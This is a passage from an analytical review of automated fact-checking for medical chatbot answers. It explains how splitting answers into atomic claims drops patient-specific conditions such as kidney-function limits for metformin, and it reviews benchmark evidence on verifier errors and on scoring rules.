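*DischargeBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It covers conversations in which an AI explains a hospital discharge to a patient. Its prompt tells an LLM to extract only statements that could be true or false about that patient's care. One example is the instruction to take 100 mg of metoprolol once a day for blood pressure and not to stop it suddenly. The LLM must split this into a dosing instruction and a warning, both of which are still claims about the patient's own treatment. This approach suits cases where the patient's prescriptions are on record, but a public chatbot usually has only what the person typed.

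### The metformin answer after splitting

Suppose that an LLM splits the metformin answer one sentence at a time, without seeing the question. It cuts the "if" clause from the dose sentence. If it turns that clause into "Your kidneys work normally", a later step discards the claim as a statement about the patient. The verifier then receives this list:

- Metformin is a medicine for type 2 diabetes.
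- Metformin reduces the amount of glucose that the liver releases.
- The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day.
- People take metformin with meals.
- Nausea is common when people start metformin.
- Diarrhoea is common when people start metformin.
- Nausea and diarrhoea from metformin often pass within a few weeks.

All seven claims are correct as general medical statements, and if the verifier passes them all, the answer scores 7/7. But the list leaves out the person's age, their eGFR, and the need for working kidneys. Someone who read only these claims could not tell that the question came from a person who should not take metformin at all.

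### How often splitting methods lose conditions

Huang and colleagues classify the faults of atomic claims. Incomplete claims, which have lost a condition or modifier from the original sentence, are the closest to condition omission. The table describes the other faults except omission, where the LLM never extracts important information.

To see how common these faults are, two of the researchers labelled 382 claims that four methods had extracted from 10 randomly chosen AskDocs answers. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The table gives the results for three of the methods.

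| Type of claim | FActScore's method (212 claims) | MedScore (86 claims) | VeriScore (24 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 17% | 74.4% | 91.7% |
| Unverifiable (about the patient or the conversation) | 37.3% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Hallucinated (adds to or distorts the sentence) | 7% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Incomplete (lacks a condition or modifier) | 14.2% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Incorrectly structured (for example, a command) | 12.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
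| Context-dependent (contains a vague reference) | 23.6% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Redundant (repeats another claim) | 12.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because one claim can have several faults. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, split the answers for both FActScore's method and MedScore. VeriScore uses its own trained version of another LLM, Mistral. Newer models may do better.

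MedScore produced far more valid claims than FActScore's method, but mainly because it avoided vague references and remarks about the conversation. The share of incomplete claims fell only from 14.2% to 10.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. The difference in counts was larger, with 9 incomplete claims in the ten answers for MedScore and 30 for FActScore's method. MedScore still dropped a condition or modifier from about one claim per answer, although Huang and colleagues designed it to keep them.

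None of the 24 sampled VeriScore claims was incomplete, but the sample is too small for this to be strong evidence. If 12% of VeriScore's claims were incomplete in the long run, a sample of 24 would still contain none about one time in twenty. VeriScore also extracts very few claims. It found none in 44 of the full set of 300 answers (14.67%), so any advice in those answers went unchecked.

The fourth method, Core, is a filter that removes duplicate claims and claims that do not match their source sentence. Huang and colleagues applied it to MedScore's claims and found that it removed both valid and invalid ones. Of the 60 claims that remained in the sample, 11.7% were still incomplete.

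These figures probably understate how many conditions go missing. The annotators marked a claim as incomplete only if it lacked a condition or modifier from the original sentence, so a missing condition from the next sentence or the patient's question did not count. Under the taxonomy, it was an error for a method to keep facts about the patient, but not to discard them.

### Clinical notes

Doctors and nurses write clinical notes for one another, in a style quite unlike a chatbot's. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs split 2,168 of these notes, from three hospital systems, into individual facts. They then used GPT-4o to measure fact precision, the share of extracted facts that follow from the note, and fact recall, the share of the note's sentences that follow from the extracted facts.

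Precision was consistently higher than recall. GPT-4o's splits of discharge summaries, which sum up a hospital stay, had 97.0% precision and 79.0% recall. Medical experts who examined the splits of 20 notes judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, but found that 12% could not be understood alone and that only 1 of the 20 splits captured everything in the note. The written guidelines for the experts give an example of a detail that can go missing. A note records that a left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has increased since the last scan, but the extracted fact is "There is a pleural effusion", which omits the growth a doctor would want to know about.

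LLMs therefore do lose qualifiers when they split notes, but the results tend to be incomplete rather than false. The reason is partly logical. A note mostly describes what is there, and a description with a detail removed is still true. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that splits "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" (a solid-looking area of lung) into five facts, such as "There is a consolidation" and "The consolidation is dense". If the original sentence is true, so are all five. With $P$ for "is a consolidation" and $Q$ for "is dense", the first of them follows like this:

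$$\exists x\,\bigl(P(x) \land Q(x)\bigr) \Rightarrow \exists x\,P(x)$$

Medical advice consists mostly of rules, and a rule that loses its condition applies to more people. Removing the condition can therefore make the advice wrong, whereas a similar cut to a note might only make it vaguer.

Clinical notes can contain conditional rules too. A discharge summary might say "restart metformin if the eGFR recovers to above 45", and an LLM splitting the note could drop the condition, as it could with a chatbot's answer. Munnangi and colleagues found that splitting loses information from notes, but they did not count lost conditions separately, so their results don't show how often the loss changes a treatment plan.

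They also tested GPT-4o's judgements against those of clinical experts on 1,036 pairs of texts. GPT-4o was correct for 96.1% of the pairs in which one text followed from the other, but for only 64.7% of the pairs in which it did not. The precision figures may therefore be somewhat too high. The result also suggests that automatically checking each claim against its source sentence would miss some unfaithful claims.

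### What a better prompt can prevent

Bad prompting could explain all of this, and there is good evidence for that view. With the same LLM and the same ten answers, MedScore's prompt produced 74.4% valid claims and FActScore's produced 17%. Splitting a conditional in two also violates the usual definition of an atomic claim. Zhang and colleagues require that an atomic claim can't be divided further without losing meaning, and by that standard "if your kidneys work normally, the starting dose is 500 mg" is already atomic.

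Some newer prompts explicitly address conditions. *TriQua* (2026) has an LLM attach qualifiers to each fact, including a "validity context" for the times, places and conditions under which it holds. It also lets the LLM split a list only if each part is a distinct claim that a verifier can check independently, which should keep the two-of-three rule for apixaban intact. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a quality test for whether each claim contains the conditions, scope and other qualifiers it needs to be accurate.

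With prompts like these, an LLM can keep an "if" clause, and it can add a condition from a neighbouring sentence if it sees the whole answer. It can also treat joint criteria as a single claim and record "A because B" as a claim alongside A and B. These methods can still fail. Huang and colleagues checked the worked examples in MedScore's prompt by hand. In one, a doctor advises a patient who is sore after surgery to become more active in small steps once the soreness starts to subside. The first claim keeps that condition, but the second, "People with soreness should start with small steps", omits it.

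Other losses would remain even if the splitting were perfect. When splitting an answer, a careful LLM would write "For people whose kidneys work normally, the usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day", and might also write "The patient's eGFR is 27". Both claims are true, but only together do they show that the dose is not meant for this patient, and a verifier that checks one claim at a time never combines them.

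The LLM could instead include the patient's details in the claim: "A person of 68 with an eGFR of 27 should start metformin at 500 mg twice a day." A verifier could find the error in that sentence, but the chatbot didn't make that claim, because its own sentence covered only people with normal kidneys. The LLM would also have to choose which details to include. The massage therapist mentioned three illnesses and four medicines, and deciding which of them matter for each piece of advice is a medical judgement that the pipeline was supposed to leave to the verifier.

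A prompt also cannot recover conditions that the original answer left out. MedScore and *TriQua* both forbid the LLM to add outside information, because LLMs sometimes invent things. If the chatbot doesn't mention that people allergic to metformin must avoid it, a faithful split won't either.

Sometimes the error is in how the claims combine. Suppose a chatbot advises the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg to take 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day, and also to take ritonavir. An LLM splits this into one claim for each drug and keeps every condition. The apixaban dose is right for her age and weight, and ritonavir may be a suitable treatment for her infection. But according to the US label, patients on that dose of apixaban should not take the two together, and a verifier that checks each claim alone does not check the combination.

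## Why a claim without its condition is marked as supported

All seven claims from the metformin answer pass the check. Someone who reads the resulting report may well conclude that the answer is right for the person who asked. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The source supports every claim on the list.
2. Together, the claims mean the same as the answer.
3. If a claim is supported in general, it is supported for this patient.
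4. The answer leaves out nothing that this patient needs.

If all four are true and the source is reliable, the answer is right for the patient. For the metformin answer, only the first is true. The list leaves out the words about normal kidneys, the dose is wrong at an eGFR of 27, and the chatbot did not mention that people with an eGFR below 30 should not take the drug.

### What a clean list establishes

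The premise that the source supports every claim is easy to defend, because anyone can compare the claims with the cited passages. This comparison can reveal that a verifier misread its source, but not that a claim is missing a condition. A pharmacist who audits the metformin report would see the usual starting dose next to a label passage with the same dose, and would agree with the verdict. To notice the missing condition, the pharmacist would have to go back to the patient's question.

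Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning by dropping conditions, breaking up joint rules and discarding facts about the patient. But even a perfect split would not make the answer right for this patient. The claim about the dose would keep its condition, the verifier would correctly mark it as supported, and the score would still be 7/7.

A more basic reply is that these tools aren't faulty when they pass an answer that doesn't suit the patient, because nobody designed them to check for that. The full title of the FActScore paper uses the term "factual precision" for what the tool measures. Huang and colleagues state that their own method measures accuracy but not completeness, and that nobody should use it in clinical practice without further validation.

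The reply is right about what the tools measure, but people use the scores for more than that. Iqbal and colleagues call automated fact-checking "a safety requirement for medical LLMs", and at least one medical model is trained with rewards for passing such checks. A precision score is evidence of safety only if the other premises also hold, so anyone who uses it as evidence of safety has to defend those premises.

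### Retrieving evidence for a general claim

The truth of a clinical claim is a function $T(c, p)$ of the claim and the patient. A verifier that receives only the claim and the passages retrieved for it computes something else:

$$V\bigl(c, R(c)\bigr)$$

Here $R(c)$ is the retrieved passages and $V$ the verdict. The patient $p$ does not appear in this expression, so two patients who receive the same claim get the same verdict. If the claim is true for one and false for the other, the verdict must be wrong for one of them, and a better verifier or a larger library would not change that.

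The search makes a wrong verdict likely for the unusual patient. "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day" contains a drug, a dose and a frequency, so the passages closest to it in meaning will probably be about ordinary dosing. US labels put contraindications in a separate section, which has less in common with the claim. The words "if your kidneys work normally" might have led the search to that section, but the splitting removed them. Losing the condition therefore creates the error and also makes the search less likely to find the passage that would reveal it.

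Huang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they read their verifiers' output by hand. Some claims were too general, typically because they were incomplete or depended on context. These claims closely matched many documents, so the verifiers marked them true when they should have been marked false for the case in question. The researchers did not count how often this happened.

In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest that loosely related references can bias a model towards accepting content it has not verified. They asked LLMs to find the errors in Chinese medical texts. DeepSeek-R1 located 75.8% of the errors without references, but only 70.7% when given three passages from journals, guidelines and other authoritative sources. With three passages from the collection that the test texts came from, it located 77.1%. A Chinese medical model called XiaoYi showed the same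 pattern with smaller differences. The models checked whole texts rather than atomic claims, and the test did not involve individual patients, so the result supports only part of this section's explanation.

The best defence of treating a claim that is supported in general as supported for the patient is that doctors do this every day. Reiter's default rules permit the inference as long as nothing known about the patient contradicts it. A doctor can check the rule against what the patient has said, but a verifier with no facts about the patient cannot, so this condition never blocks the inference. The verdict will still be right for most people, who are not exceptions. But patients with a serious illness often mention it because they expect it to matter, and these systems may discard that information before the check begins.

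### Instructions to judge claims in general

Some verifiers do receive the patient's details. Iqbal and colleagues' retrieval-based verifier gets the original question and a short summary that can include age, illnesses and drugs. It checks snippets, which are groups of related clauses, and its prompt includes the instruction "Judge the snippet as a general medical statement, NOT vignette applicability." A vignette is a written patient case. An LLM following this instruction should mark the usual starting dose of metformin as supported even when its input includes the patient's eGFR of 27.

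Under the same prompt, a wrong target population is a serious error, as in "Metformin is a treatment for type 1 diabetes". This is consistent with the instruction, because the claim about the starting dose doesn't mention a population that could be wrong.

The verifier's prompt also includes an instruction to overlook rare exceptions to generalizations. If the evidence is mixed, a claim with specific names, numbers or mechanisms counts as false, but a broadly true generic statement counts as true unless something specific in it is wrong. The verifier can therefore treat a claim more leniently once it has lost its details.

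The instruction is sensible because the benchmark's annotators judged each snippet once in general and once for the patient, and a verifier needs to know which judgement to make. The error comes later, if someone treats the general verdict as a verdict for the patient.

When an LLM relies on its own knowledge, Huang and colleagues use a stricter prompt that instructs it to answer "False" if there is not enough context to verify the claim. The model should then reject vague claims such as "Ice is good for this situation". It is less likely to reject a dose stated without its condition, because nothing in the wording suggests that context is missing.

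### Evidence that has lost its own limits

The retrieved evidence may itself omit the limits of a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether LLMs preserve such limits. The study collected 4,900 summaries that 10 LLMs wrote from 200 research abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Coders recorded whether each original and each summary contained a generalized conclusion, which could be a generic statement, a finding put in the present tense, or a recommendation to act.

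Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When researchers asked LLaMA 3.3 70B for summaries without inaccuracies, 93 of its 100 summaries contained one. For the three models with the largest increases (LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek), the share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than in the originals, depending on the prompt. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for most models.

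Expert-written summaries in the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch* did not generalize significantly more than the full articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with the expert summaries. Summaries by the Claude models, which were tested only on abstracts, did not differ significantly from the originals. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

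A trial of dulaglutide, another diabetes drug, found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety. A verifier that retrieved this summary could find support for claims that go beyond the trial.

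However, the summary still states which patients the trial was about. In another example counted as an overgeneralization, the abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". The percentages therefore show that LLMs often broaden findings, but not how often they leave out the patient group, which the study did not measure.

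The effect on a checker also depends on what it retrieves. Huang and colleagues retrieved five passages per claim, and 91.4% of the passages came from PubMed, a database of research abstracts, which researchers mostly write themselves. Iqbal and colleagues' verifier also searches the open web, where it could find LLM-written summaries. Neither team measured how often an overgeneralized source led to a wrong verdict.

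### Missing warnings

Because the metformin answer contains no warning about low kidney function, the verifier has no such claim to test.

The score can even discourage a chatbot from giving the warning, because adding a true claim cannot raise a perfect score and may lower it. The answer already has 7 supported claims out of 7. If the chatbot added the warning, the score would stay at 100% (8/8) if the verifier found evidence for it, but fall to 87.5% (7/8) if the search missed the relevant passage. This is a realistic risk, because about 30% of MedScore's claims failed the check against retrieved passages, even though the answers came from doctors' replies.

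Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure missing information. They count the answers in which a splitter found no claims, which shows when the splitter skipped something the chatbot wrote, but not whether the chatbot left out something the patient needs. Measuring the chatbot's omissions would require a list of everything a complete answer should contain, and no such list exists for most questions from the public.

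No answer is complete, and the premise requires only what this patient needs. For the person with an eGFR of 27, that includes one sentence about kidney function. If a chatbot listed every risk of metformin, the one that matters would be hard to find, and doctors leave most of them out too. Choosing the right sentence requires facts about the patient. The K-QA physicians marked some statements as essential, but only for questions they had first answered by hand.

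### Scores that average over claims

Many evaluations report only the share of claims that passed. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which 19 are harmless and supported and one is dangerous. If the verifier catches the dangerous claim, the score is

$$\frac{19}{20} = 95\%$$

If the verifier misses it, the score is 100%. The answer therefore scores at least 95% whether or not the verifier notices the danger.

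How much a dangerous claim lowers the score also depends on the method used to split the answer into claims. With one failed claim, an AskDocs answer of average length would score about 97% if split by FActScore's method, 92% by MedScore's and 75% by VeriScore's. A chatbot can also raise its score by adding true but unimportant sentences without removing the dangerous claim.

Averaging over many answers also hides how the failed claims are distributed. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and the overall score is 95%, 100 claims have failed. They could all be in five answers that are wrong throughout, or there could be one in every answer. Five patients would receive at least one failed claim in the first case, and 100 would in the second.

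A simple alternative is to fail the whole answer if any claim fails. Iqbal and colleagues describe this as FActScore's default, although FActScore itself reports the proportion of supported claims. The rule prevents 19 harmless claims from hiding a dangerous one that the verifier has caught. It does nothing about a dangerous claim that the verifier passed, and it makes false alarms costly. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these errors are independent, the chance that a fully correct answer with 20 claims passes is

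$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Nearly two thirds of correct answers would fail. Allowing one failed claim would reduce this to about a quarter, but an answer with a single dangerous claim could then pass.

Iqbal and colleagues tested five such rules. The table applies each one to the answer with 20 claims, assuming the verifier correctly marked only the dangerous claim as false.

| The answer fails if | Result for this answer |
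|---|---|
| Any claim is false | Fails |
| At least two claims are false | Passes |
| Most claims are false | Passes |
| All claims are false | Passes |
| The first claim is false | Passes, unless the dangerous claim comes first |

The study tested whether the comparison between atomic claims and snippets depends on how many false units it takes for an answer to fail. It used false-class F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false items a verifier catches with how often its "false" verdicts are right. Snippets did clearly better in 12 of 14 settings when an answer needed two false units to fail, and in 7 when one was enough. When every unit had to be false, atomic claims scored 0.015 higher on MedHallu, a set of correct and invented answers to research questions.

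The choice of rule can therefore change which method looks better. Iqbal and colleagues recommend that evaluations always state which rule they use, but their test does not establish which one protects patients best. The rule that most favours snippets would also let a single dangerous claim through.

### When checkers reject correct text

Verifiers also make the opposite error and flag correct text as wrong. He and colleagues collected 2,116 Chinese texts, mainly from a medical encyclopedia, with others from question-and-answer pages and forums. Half were correct and half contained one error, such as a list of symptoms of varicose veins that included intermittent cardiac arrest. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91.0% of the texts that contained an error, but only 54.9% of the texts it flagged had one.

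Because the two halves are equal in size, the share of correct texts that it wrongly flagged follows from its recall $r$ (the share of wrong texts flagged) and its precision $q$ (the share of flagged texts that were wrong):

$$\frac{r(1-q)}{q} = \frac{0.910 \times 0.451}{0.549} \approx 0.75$$

DeepSeek-R1 flagged about three quarters of the correct texts. When several copies of the model debated each text, they caught 95.7% of the wrong texts but flagged about 84% of the correct ones. He et al. call this "over-criticism". They suggest that an agent in a debate contributes more visibly by proposing a new error than by agreeing with a correct text.

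DeepSeek-R1's F1 score on this task was 0.685. A program that flagged every text would score 0.667, and three medical professionals averaged 0.752. The test overstates how often models would reject ordinary medical text, because the researchers had removed the texts that all seven of their screening models classified correctly. Giving DeepSeek-R1 three passages of evidence from the same collection as the test texts reduced its false alarms to about 49% of the correct texts.

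Bad splitting can also make correct answers look worse. The next table gives the average scores Huang and colleagues obtained for their 300 AskDocs answers, excluding those in which a method found no claims.

| Verification | FActScore's claims | MedScore's claims | VeriScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own knowledge | 32% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3, own knowledge | 46% | 78% | 77% |
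| OpenBioLLM, own knowledge | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3, doctor's reply | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3, retrieved passages | 50% | 70% | 68% |

FActScore's claims scored 11 to 45 percentage points lower than MedScore's in every row. Many were vague fragments or remarks about the conversation, which GPT-4o tended to mark false. When claims were checked against the doctor's reply, such remarks often passed, which raised the score without showing that any medical advice was right.

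Missing evidence also lowers scores. With five retrieved passages per claim, more than 70% of the "false" verdicts on MedScore's claims were due to a lack of direct evidence. Retrieving 25 passages instead of 5 increased the average score from 67% to 73%. Some of that increase probably came from true claims whose supporting evidence was now retrieved, but more passages also give an overly broad claim more chances to match something. Huang and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

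The two kinds of error can cancel out in the score. Suppose nine of an answer's ten claims are right for the patient and one is wrong. If the verifier rejects one of the right claims and passes the wrong one, the score is still 90%, the true share of right claims. A stricter verifier would not necessarily help. It might reject more of the vague fragments, but it would still pass the usual starting dose of metformin, because the label gives that dose.

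## How often answers and checks fail on the patient's circumstances

When a checker gives each claim a single verdict, nobody can count the claims that are right in general but wrong for the patient. Iqbal and colleagues made this count possible with MedSNIP-Bench, a benchmark of 276 LLM answers to medical questions, divided into 2,524 snippets. Each snippet has one label for general correctness and another for correctness for the patient. The two labels differ for 124 snippets (4.9%).

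### Who made the labels

The answers come from the study by Kim and colleagues, in which medical experts had already marked each atomic claim as true or false. Of the 276 answers, 140 are to short consumer questions of 2 to 31 words, such as whether someone can take Nyquil and Benadryl at the same time. The other 136 are to exam-style cases of 112 to 254 words. One case describes a one-year-old girl with increasingly frequent seizures and lists her medicines. The question is what her doctors should do next.

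Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped the claims into snippets, edited an LLM's draft of each snippet and added the two labels. They could see the physicians' verdicts, but the physicians had given each claim only one. The distinction between right in general and right for this patient therefore comes from the annotators, who were not working as doctors. Whenever the two labels differed, the annotator had to explain why in a note, which makes careless differences less likely.

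All six annotators labelled the same 64 snippets. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.662 for general correctness and 0.472 for patient correctness. Although they had the same written instructions, the annotators agreed less on whether a statement suits a patient than on whether it is good medicine in general.

Even on the easier label, at least one annotator disagreed with the others on 12 of the 64 snippets (19%), far more than the 4.9% of snippets whose two labels differ. The 64 snippets may have been harder than average, because Iqbal and colleagues chose them to cover a range of labels and structures. Still, some of the 124 differences probably come from uncertain judgements rather than from anything about the patient.

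### Which way the labels differ

The published error rates allow an estimate of which way the labels differ in the 124 cases. Annotators marked 13.6% of all snippets as false in general and 10.5% as false for the patient. The separate rates for consumer questions and exam cases narrow these shares down to 344 and 264 snippets, respectively.

Let $a$ be the number of snippets that are wrong in general but right for the patient, and $b$ the number that are right in general but wrong for the patient. Snippets that are wrong in both senses count towards both totals, so they cancel out in the difference:

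$$a + b = 124 \qquad\qquad a - b = 344 - 264 = 80$$

This gives $a = 102$ and $b = 22$. The full breakdown is then as follows.

| | Right for the patient | Wrong for the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in general | 2,158 | 22 | 2,180 |
| Wrong in general | 102 | 242 | 344 |
| Total | 2,260 | 264 | 2,524 |

The table is an inference from rounded percentages, and it assumes that every snippet has two true-or-false labels.

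Suppose a checker judged every one of these snippets correctly as a general statement, and a reader took its verdicts to be about the patient. Of the 2,180 snippets that passed, 22 (1%) would be wrong for the patient. Of the 344 that failed, 102 (30%) would be right. On this benchmark, the checker would reject suitable advice more than four times as often as it would pass unsuitable advice.

Of the 264 snippets that were wrong for the patient, 242 were also wrong in general, so a good general checker could catch them. The other 22, about 8%, were wrong only for the patient and may affect as many as 22 of the 276 answers.

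Many snippets are wrong in general but right for the patient because a typical exam case requires choosing the best next step for one person. The answer may be "start clozapine", which is wrong as advice for everyone with schizophrenia but may be right for a man who has already tried two other antipsychotics without success.

### What could change the estimate

Annotators could also label a snippet ambiguous, and the effect on the estimate depends on whether the total of 124 includes snippets with one ambiguous label. If it does, at most 22 snippets can be right in general and wrong for the patient. If it doesn't, and annotators often changed "false" in general to "ambiguous" for the patient, the true number could be higher than 22.

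The wording of the snippets probably matters more. The annotators rewrote each snippet so that a reader could judge it without the question. In exam cases, they replaced "the patient" with a description such as "a 23-year-old male". The more of the patient's details a snippet contains, the closer the two labels come to measuring the same thing. For example, 500 mg twice a day is right in general as a starting dose of metformin, but "A person with an eGFR of 27 should start metformin at 500 mg twice a day" is wrong in both senses. It would count among the 242 even though it is wrong only because of the patient's kidney function.

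Adding only some of the details can have the opposite effect. "The next step for a 23-year-old male with schizophrenia is clozapine" may be right for the man in the case, but it still looks wrong as a general statement because it leaves out the two drugs that failed. Both effects would make the dangerous kind of error look rarer than it is. The 22 is therefore better read as a count for text that already contains part of the patient's history than as a rate for ordinary atomic claims, which often contain none.

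The length of the question matters too. Iqbal and colleagues say the differing labels are concentrated in the exam cases. The error rates limit how concentrated they can be, since at least 35 of the 124 must come from consumer questions and so at most 89 come from exam cases. The differing labels therefore make up at most about 6% of the snippets in answers to exam cases and at least 3% in answers to consumer questions. Answers to exam cases contain more reasoning from the patient's findings to a conclusion, and the cases contain more facts that can make a general statement wrong.

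A consumer question of 31 words or fewer can include few such facts, and annotators could judge only the patient it described. The 4.9% therefore measures how often the stated facts about a patient change the verdict, and including the unstated ones could only raise that figure.

### Answers that ignore what the patient wrote

Annotators can label only what a chatbot wrote, so the benchmark does not cover answers that overlook something the patient mentioned. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by comparing LLM answers with doctors' replies to real cases. They collected 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese. For each case, an LLM turned the doctor's advice into criteria, about six on average, and GPT-4.1 decided whether an answer met them.

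Of the 38 LLMs tested, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. All of the models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Some criteria concern accuracy, and others concern what Yan and colleagues call context awareness, which is whether the answer takes account of the patient's history, location and stated limits, and asks for clarification when necessary. The researchers also examined the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. GPT-4.1 described why each answer had failed, and they grouped these descriptions into types. The next table gives the share of criteria that each model failed and the number of its 100 lowest-scoring cases that showed either of the two most common faults.

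| Model | Accuracy criteria failed | Context criteria failed | Neglected the patient's details | Applied a guideline too broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 48% | 35 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 42% | 56% | 43 | 23 |
| Baichuan M3 | 44% | 60% | 41 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45% | 56% | 45 | 32 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46% | 58% | 40 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 65% | 48 | 28 |

Every model failed more of the context criteria than of the accuracy criteria, by 11 to 16 percentage points.

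Two faults account for 63 of GPT-5.2's 100 worst cases. In some, the answer neglects relevant history or test results that the patient supplied, and so gives generic advice or overlooks a contraindication. In others, it applies a guideline too broadly and gives advice that is correct in theory but unsuitable for the patient. Gaps in medical knowledge account for 8 cases, and invented facts for none. A checker that compares claims with medical sources is best at finding wrong or invented facts, so it might find little to correct in most of these answers.

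The 100 worst cases are less than 4% of the benchmark, so the figures describe a model's worst answers, not its answers in general. The counts across all types of error add up to more than 100 for GPT-OSS 120B (123) and Qwen3-14B (133), which suggests that some cases fell under more than one type. Without those two models, the share of cases with neglected details ranges from 35% to 43%, rather than reaching the 48% in the paper's abstract.

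The instructions to GPT-4.1 may also have influenced the result. They included a sample explanation in which a model recognized the disease but overlooked a contraindication in pregnancy, and this example may have made GPT-4.1 quicker to find the same fault in other answers. Two physicians checked a sample of the cases, criteria and grades, but not the explanations of why answers failed.

Some low scores may also be due to the cases themselves, for example when the doctor's reply was only one of several reasonable answers. Yan and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that different models failed on different cases. Their measure of overlap averages 0.24, which means two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, compared with about 4 if they had failed at random. So the models do differ, but some cases were hard for several of them, and poor reference answers could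 be one reason.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they lacked medical knowledge. On cases from January 2026, access to retrieved medical sources raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, and the researchers conclude that knowledge gaps explain part of the failures. But the same access raised the score of GPT-5.2, the strongest model, only from 36.8% to 37.2%. This small gain fits the finding that, in its worst answers, the model mainly failed to apply what it knew to the patient.

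The benchmark is easier than ordinary use in one respect. It includes only cases in which the patient's account contained more than half of the facts that an LLM judged necessary for an answer, and people who type a question into a chatbot may well supply less. In a small group of its cases, a good answer would begin by asking for missing information, but even the best models often gave advice without asking.

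### Questions that depend on what the patient is doing

Sometimes the missing fact concerns what the patient is doing at that moment, so it is not in any medical record. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients, average age 72.5, who were learning to care for a surgical wound. The patients practised a 14-step procedure on a mock wound and could put questions to a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes.

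They asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. For 67 of these (41.9%), the right reply depended on what the patient was holding, what the dressing looked like or what the patient had already done, so knowing the procedure was not enough. A typical example is "Is this the tape?", whose answer is not in any guideline.

Bali and colleagues then put the same questions to seven LLMs from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. None of them could see the patient. Given only the conversation, the models made an error in 68% of replies on average. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a four-page handout on wound care reduced it to 55%. The best model still made an error in 39% of its replies.

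Having all 14 steps of the procedure also led models to tell the patient to go on to a later step in 35 cases where they had not done so before. The opposite change happened in only 7 cases. One patient had just taken off the gauze and asked whether to throw it away. Gemini 1.5 Flash said yes and added that the patient should now wash the wound. Washing is the next step, so a verifier with the procedure as its source would mark that instruction as supported, even though nothing in the conversation established that the patient was ready to wash the wound.

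In a second test, the researchers told the models to avoid these errors by offering a description or asking a question instead of guessing what they could not see, and by waiting until the patient had finished the current step before moving on. They retested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 and added the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models still made errors in 36.3% to 59.1% of their replies, averaged over the three amounts of background information. The lowest error rate for any single combination of model and amount of information was 28.1%.

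These percentages include plain mistakes about wound care as well as failures to consider the patient's circumstances. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told one patient that a particular side of the dressing had to face the wound, although either side would do. In the first test, about a third of the errors were treating something unseen as known or moving on too early, which would be roughly 18% of replies with all the background information available. That figure is rough because GPT-4o assigned the types of error, and the human check covered only whether a reply contained an error. The study covers one simple task and no questions about kidney function, pregnancy or combinations of drugs.

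Bali and colleagues worked with a medical professional to write replies for comparison, and these show that an assistant can help without knowing everything about the patient. In 36 of the 171 cases, the reply described an object so that the patient could identify it. In 5, it gave a condition the patient could check, such as the dressing covering the whole wound. In 4, it asked what the patient meant. A reply that includes a condition also suits claim-by-claim checking better, because the claim is true for every patient and the patient can see whether the condition holds.

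### How well a passing verdict predicts a correct claim

A passing verdict can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. Vladika and colleagues asked medically trained evaluators to review the verdicts of their claim-by-claim system, which used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They tested it on four sets of questions: two about guidelines for prostate and breast cancer, one about 40 real patients whose treatment had been discussed by a hospital's tumour board (a group of cancer specialists), and one about neurology, taken from an earlier study.

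| Set | Answers | Claims | Wrong claims caught | Flagged claims that were wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for development | 50 | 428 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 404 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board | 40 | 519 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

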